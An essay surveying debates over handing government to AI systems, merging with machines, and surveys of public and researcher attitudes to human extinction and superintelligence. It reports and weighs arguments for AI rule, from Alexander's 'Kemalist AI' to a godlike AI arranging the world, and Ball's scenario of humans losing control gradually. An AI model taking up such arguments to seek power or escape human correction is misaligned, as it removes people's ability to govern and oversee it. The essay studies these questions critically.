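Dividing resources leaves open who governs. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who had earlier asked whether the future should be human, complained that critics were confusing successionism with support for handover, which puts human interests first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander finds handover plausible. In his view the state exists to provide services such as public order, and if machines would provide them better, we should automate government as we would automate rubbish collection. He described five versions, from the weakest to the strongest:

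1. Kemalist AI: machines that have replaced human soldiers are loyal to democracy itself, so no president or general can use them to seize power.
2. President Claude: an AI that is honest and has no ambitions of its own may stand for election.
3. Parliament of Angels: every citizen has an AI delegate, which votes as they would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. They can overrule it.
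4. Night Watchman: this version takes its name from the minimal state of political theory, which protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone.
5. God: once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

The weakest version has a problem that its name suggests. Soldiers who are loyal to an ideal have to decide for themselves when a government has betrayed it. Turkish officers who considered themselves guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Alexander has a serious reason for taking that risk. Would-be tyrants today depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate, and machines may soon replace both.

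His comparison with rubbish collection works best for the versions that people can reverse. A town can change its contractor, and voters could remove an AI president after four years, at least in theory, but nobody could remove "God".

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, attacked the strongest version in November. Someone building AI at a big company had told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but that he feared extinction more. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Her point about consent is the hardest to answer. The staff of a few companies cannot agree to a new form of government on behalf of 8 billion people, and even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not bind people born in 2200. Supporters could let the arrangement lapse every twenty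 years unless voters renewed it, but a ruler much more persuasive than its opponents might win every vote.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people might hand over control without ever deciding to. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which he presents as his own view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If competition pushes every company the same way, humans lose control of the economy, and then of politics, without any machine rebelling. The title refers to a belief he says is common among people building AI, that some such outcome is inevitable.

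Ball rejects it and calls himself a human chauvinist. He argues that humans should stay in charge because they made civilisation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that he never explains what is good about humans that would justify this. The appeal to history is weak on its own, since founding a firm does not give someone the right to run it for ever, and people alive today inherited most of civilisation rather than built it. Ball also gives a better reason, that citizens do not lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement. If greater intelligence does not give one person the right to rule another, it does not give a machine that right either.

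On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were criticising the idea, which its sources described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent systems. In a reply quoted by NDTV Profit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that autocrats have claimed since ancient times to decide better and faster than democracies, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thought that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI."

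It applies well to "God", but less well to an AI that voters can remove or a delegate that each citizen can overrule. Amodei also distinguished governing the world from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. Ball's company shows how automating tasks could become a way of governing. If an AI drafts a country's budget, predicts its effects and answers the finance minister's questions about it, the minister still signs the budget but may no longer decide much. Amodei accepts that some automation needs limits, such as AI systems building their successors without meaningful human supervision.

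Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. *Being Against Handoverism* accepts that Amodei's post matches what he has always said in public, but doubts that he or his rivals have any plan other than handover. Boaz Barak, for instance, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest. According to the blog, this would require capping the pace of progress, which nobody knows how to do. It concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids handover and is no worse than it.

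### Whether life keeps its value when people no longer decide

Most people in history had no say in who ruled them. A weaver in eighteenth-century Prussia could not vote, but he could take pride in his cloth, bring up his children and argue with his neighbours about God. Hardly anyone thinks his life was worthless. So human life can keep much of its value without self-government, and someone who cares above all that it continues could accept a kind AI ruler.

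However, the weaver's king was human, other people could influence his decisions, and the weaver's descendants eventually got the vote. A permanent handover would end that possibility. People also value self-government for more than its results. Many people who demanded independence from colonial rule were not satisfied to hear that the colonial power ran the railways better, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions, including bad ones.

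Elon Musk's expectation that humans living with a superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors" leaves out much of what people would lose. A Labrador can have an excellent life without a say in where the family lives because, unlike a person, it has no plans that depend on the decision. Teslo also asks how people would remain useful to one another. A nurse could still choose her own friends and religion under AI rule, but if every patient preferred a machine, she would no longer be useful to them as a nurse, and her freedom to choose could not restore that.

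The lab employee's argument does not depend on denying this loss, only on the danger of extinction being greater. Suppose a future in which humans govern themselves is worth 1, that self-government accounts for a fraction *s* of that value, and that handover would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 1 per cent. Handover is then the better choice if

0.99 × (1 − *s*) > 0.8, or *s* < 0.19.

Someone who thinks that self-government makes up a tenth of the value should accept handover, but should take the risk if they put it at a third. This calculation assumes that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. If people could refrain, and their risk of extinction were then 2 per cent, refraining would be worth 0.98. Handover would then be better only if *s*, self-government's share of the value, were below about 0.01. This comparison leaves out the cures and wealth that superintelligence might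 bring, which people would give up by refraining.

Humans might also go on governing themselves without governing everything. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868 and could not defend itself against its neighbours, but its citizens still make their own laws. Humans could be in a similar position if they ran the Earth while artificial minds ran the rest of the galaxy. They would probably have to accept some outside rules, such as a ban on building a rival superintelligence. This arrangement would satisfy someone who wants people to decide how they live, but not someone who wants humanity to decide the future of the universe. It would last only as long as the artificial minds respected the border.

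### Merging with the machines

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman proposed that humans merge with AI so that everyone would be on one team. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Dominance is harder to share than resources, because two populations can both have plenty of energy but cannot both be the more powerful. But they need not fight over dominance if one of them does not seek it. Liechtenstein is not trying to become the dominant power in Europe, and minds of the kind Shulman and Bostrom want to design would not try to dominate humans.

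Joining one team might not bring peace either, since humans already belong to one species and still go to war. Some people would also refuse to merge or be unable to afford it. According to The Nation, the owners of the technology probably would not let everyone merge. The world might then contain unaltered humans, merged humans and purely artificial minds, and so have more potential rivals than before.

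Altman's idea of a merger ranges from close friendship with a chatbot, through electrodes in the brain, to what he told The New Yorker in 2016 was the "full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains into the cloud. Uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. Friendship with a chatbot leaves the human species as it was, but if everyone uploaded and nobody kept a body, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct.

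Torres considers the word "successionism" misleading because it suggests machines displacing people and leaves out the people who hope to become digital beings themselves. Torres describes a two-step plan to create or become a new species of "posthumans" and then let it replace humanity. People who hold the coexistence view want only the first step, but Torres predicts that the second would follow because posthumans would find better uses for the resources humans consume.

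Torres is right that the narrow word lets people who expect biological humanity to end sound like its defenders. But Torres's own label for the wider outlook, "pro-extinctionist", makes people who want humans and posthumans to live side by side sound as if they want humanity to end. They may be naive about the danger, but that doesn't mean they want it. Torres also treats the danger as nearly certain, when it depends on whether posthumans would care about the people they had left behind, some of whom would be their parents.

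Whether people merge with machines by choice matters too. The Nation quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." If employers hired only people with implants, a bus driver who got one to keep her job would have consented in the way that Ball's company owners consent to giving up control. Each choice makes sense to the person making it, but together they could lead to an outcome that almost nobody wanted. *Humanity's Next Leap* nevertheless presents merging as a way for humans to keep control of the world. If it worked, the bus driver would keep some influence by becoming a different kind of being.

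### Biological, personal and cultural continuity

People who disagree about uploading often want different things to continue. Biological continuity means that humans continue to be born to humans. Personal continuity means that particular people live on, and cultural continuity means that somebody carries on human languages, arts and ways of life.

| Future | Biological | Personal | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
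| Humans live on beside artificial minds | Yes | For a normal lifespan | Yes |
| Everyone uploads | No | Only if an upload is the same person | Probably, with large changes |
| Artificial minds inherit our culture after people die out | No | No | In part |
| Machines raise children from embryos and teach them nothing of our past | Yes | No | No |

The parent who wrote "I would prefer my child to live" wanted that same child to survive. Uploading would achieve this only if the upload were really the child. Suppose a woman gets up unharmed from a brain scan, and a simulation in the computer remembers her life. If someone then proposed to kill her, she would not be reassured to hear that she had already survived in the computer. A scan that destroys the brain produces the same simulation, and it is hard to see how the original's death could make the copy the same person. Derek Parfit would have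 answered that strict identity is not what matters, and that having your memories and character continue is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who agrees with him can welcome uploading, as long as the simulation is conscious.

Personal continuity would still not satisfy everyone who values humanity. If 8 billion uploads lived for a million years and never had children, nobody now alive would have lost anything by Parfit's standard, but the chain of generations that Scheffler wants to preserve would have ended. Much of what fills human lives now, such as pregnancy, growing up and caring for the old, would have ended too. Frick thinks humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake, so on his view this could be a loss even if every upload was happy.

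Biological continuity does not seem to be enough either. Children raised from embryos by machines, without learning any human language or story, would belong to our species, and we would want them to have good lives. But they would not fulfil the hopes of a Welsh speaker who wanted her language to survive, or a Buddhist who wanted people to go on practising his religion. Cultural continuity is the easiest of the three for artificial minds to provide, because they already learn from what people have written. They would carry on less of the parts of a culture that need a body or a family, such as a mother singing her baby to sleep.

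People may want humanity to continue because they are attached to particular people, to the species or to its ways of life, and these reasons support different futures. A world in which some people uploaded their minds while others went on having children could preserve all three, if the uploads left the others enough room.

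## What surveys and experiments show about attitudes to human extinction

Philosophers often rely on guesses about how other people feel. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that killed nearly everyone than between that war and one that killed everyone. Scheffler expected people to despair if they learned that the last generation had already been born. Psychologists can test such guesses with surveys, although people's answers about an imagined catastrophe may not match their reactions to a real one.

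### Parfit's comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which was the bigger change for the worse, going from no deaths to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to 100. They classed anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

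Some participants saw one of four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

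| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited this last group through social media and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

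Parfit was right about most people, but the result doesn't mean that they care little about the species. In a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. Suppose someone weighs deaths equally and thinks that the end of humanity, apart from the deaths themselves, is as bad as 4 billion deaths. They will still say that the first step is worse, because the second is only as bad as 5.6 billion deaths. They would count as finding extinction uniquely bad only if they thought the end of humanity was worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

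### Victims, the future and the species

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports the first part. People feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and more of them found zebra extinction uniquely bad than found human extinction uniquely bad. This difference may come entirely from caring less about the zebras that die, so it doesn't show that people value the zebra species above their own.

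The sterility version is the closest to a peaceful extinction, but its results are less clear. The rise from 19 to 29 per cent among Americans fell just short of statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. Even in Britain, 53 per cent thought the first step was worse, although nobody died. They may have been thinking of the billions of people who would want children but be unable to have them. The catastrophe took away the choice to have children, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would judge an extinction that humanity freely chose.

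Describing a utopia had the largest effect, which suggests that many people care whether the future is good. But that version also told participants that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture for ever, so some may have been reacting to this. Participants also were not necessarily adding up happy lives, as the total view does. In a separate study by the same researchers, 183 Americans were asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. These answers correlated only weakly with how likely they were to call extinction bad (0.22). How good they expected the future to be correlated more strongly with how bad they thought extinction was (0.51).

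The experiments therefore give good evidence that people care about the victims and about a good future, but they can't show whether people also care about the species itself. In every version about humans, extinction left nobody to carry on, so someone who wanted *Homo sapiens* to survive and someone who wanted any happy, civilised beings to survive would both have had reason to regret it.

### Why people call extinction bad

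In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups of Americans and one group in China between 2022 and 2024, and asked for the reasons behind their views. In each group, between 66 and 70 per cent said that human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, between 6 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest, roughly a quarter, said neither. In the 2019 study, 78 per cent called extinction bad, but respondents could answer only "bad" or "not bad".

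The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. Artificial successors could preserve much of the progress. The duty to future generations depends on whether artificial generations count, and the pain is a reason not to kill people. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They thought a painless extinction less bad, but on average they still thought it bad.

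Most of these respondents do not treat extinction as an emergency. The median American in the first group put its probability this century at 5 per cent, and said the probability would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is put. When Coleman and colleagues asked one American group whether reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

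All these samples were small or came from people paid to take online surveys, who may not be typical. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative American sample with one from Prolific, the recruitment site that supplied most of Coleman's participants and the British adults in the 2019 experiments. The Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex, but its attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the representative sample. Attitudes to extinction might differ too.

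### Surveys on superintelligence and digital minds

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to animals and artificial minds, runs a long-term survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports its results from 2021 and 2023, based on nationally representative samples totalling 3,500 American adults. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. In the same year, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respectful treatment, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. These answers are consistent, because a person can oppose creating a new kind of being and still think that people should treat it decently if it is created.

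The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, reports that 64 per cent of American adults in a poll conducted for it thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they have proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. The poll had 2,000 respondents, ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The 64 per cent combines people who object to superintelligence under any conditions with people who would welcome a safe one, so it could include both people who oppose replacement on principle and supporters of Faggella's "worthy successor".

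People give milder answers to questions about AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. About 36 per cent agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Many respondents were presumably thinking of the chatbots they already use. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens to pick all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious", at 54 per cent, and "concerned", at 47 per cent.

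Expecting AI to end humanity is also different from minding whether it does. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a late 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov. Its headline finding is a forecast that Druggan and the parent who answered him could both agree with.

Pollsters appear not to have asked the public directly about peaceful replacement. They could do so by adapting the 2019 experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100, 100 would stand for a future in which humans flourish for a million years, and 0 for one in which humans voluntarily die out and nothing follows. Participants would score a third future, in which humans voluntarily die out and equally happy artificial minds carry on. A score near 100 would suggest that a person mainly wants the future to go well, and a score near 0 that they want it to be human. Researchers would have to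 tell participants to assume that the artificial minds are conscious, and check that they had accepted this. Otherwise a low score might only show doubt about machine consciousness.

### Opinion among AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked how likely a disaster is. In January 2024, Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, most of whom saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would pose an existential threat. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40 per cent of them wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems, while 48.5 per cent expected AI to benefit humanity in the long run. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the share of all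 AI researchers who want a slowdown could be anywhere from about 30 to 49 per cent.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse the reasons guests on Lex Fridman's podcast gave for their views on AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. So most of the public disagreement about AI risk is not about whether AI should succeed humanity. However, podcast guests aren't a representative group, and speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. A model might easily attribute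 the conventional view that extinction is bad to a speaker who had not expressed it.

There are no comparable figures for how many AI researchers support succession or handover, only impressions. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Teslo published her own essay on the subject only three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She had overheard people say that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if something better replaced it, but she thought this view was uncommon and that most people she met wanted humanity to survive. Like Lanier, she was generalising from the people she happened to meet.

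Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret, because "supports handover" can mean several things. The lab employee who spoke to Teslo preferred handover to extinction, but a survey that asked only about support might count him with people who think AI would govern better than humans. To tell them apart, the survey would need separate questions about what respondents expect, what they would choose if nobody had to build superintelligence, and what they would settle for.

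Public statements by senior figures can't replace a survey either. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Being Against Handoverism* notes that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also rejected the idea. Both may well be sincere, but an executive who disagreed would have good reason to keep quiet, since handover seems unpopular and Druggan lost his job after posting his views.

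### Whether the answers survive reflection

People may not keep their quick survey answers in reflective equilibrium. In the British sample, a short reminder about the long term raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 50 per cent. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might lead more people to Parfit's view.

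That is possible, but the reminder supported only one side. A fair test would also remind some participants that people who never exist cannot miss anything, as Lenman or Narveson might argue, and see how many changed their minds. Being good at puzzles also doesn't show that someone has thought about extinction. The people devoted to reducing existential risk had presumably thought about it a lot, and 86 per cent of them found extinction uniquely bad. But many probably chose that cause because they already held this view.

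Longer prompts have had mixed effects. Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants at what probability preventing the death of everyone in a city of a million people would become the top priority. The median threshold for human extinction then fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants gave extinction no more weight against health care or education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change people's priorities either. People may hold these priorities firmly, or they may not have connected the training with them.

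Attitudes to AI itself can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with reflection. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from one party to the other, the figures were 44 and 56 per cent. Support for strict regulation was similar in both parties, at 62 and 57 per cent, so it may depend less on who is in office.

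### Consent and correctness

When the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He said that his organisation had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. This objection is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on whether the public's values are correct. Residents can object to not being consulted about a road even if it turns out to be useful. If most people oppose a project that could kill them, a company cannot claim to be acting with their consent.

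But a poll has less authority than a vote, because the people who answered had no chance to debate the question or hold anyone to the result. American adults also make up only about 3 per cent of the world's population. A poll that found majority support would do even less to legitimise the project, because a majority cannot consent to a serious risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

Survey results can also be used to check philosophers' claims about what everyone believes. If roughly a quarter of people say that human extinction would be neither good nor bad, its badness is not obvious to every sane person. This weakens the case for treating human survival as a self-evident axiom, at least if those people understood the question. It does not refute people who value survival for other reasons.

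Even unanimous agreement would not prove the value correct. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021. Such marriages were no more wrong in 1958 than they are now. A moral realist will say that the 1958 majority was mistaken about a fact. An anti-realist may say that many of its members would have changed their minds if they had reflected properly. On either view, being in the minority would not in itself make Druggan or the parent mistaken.
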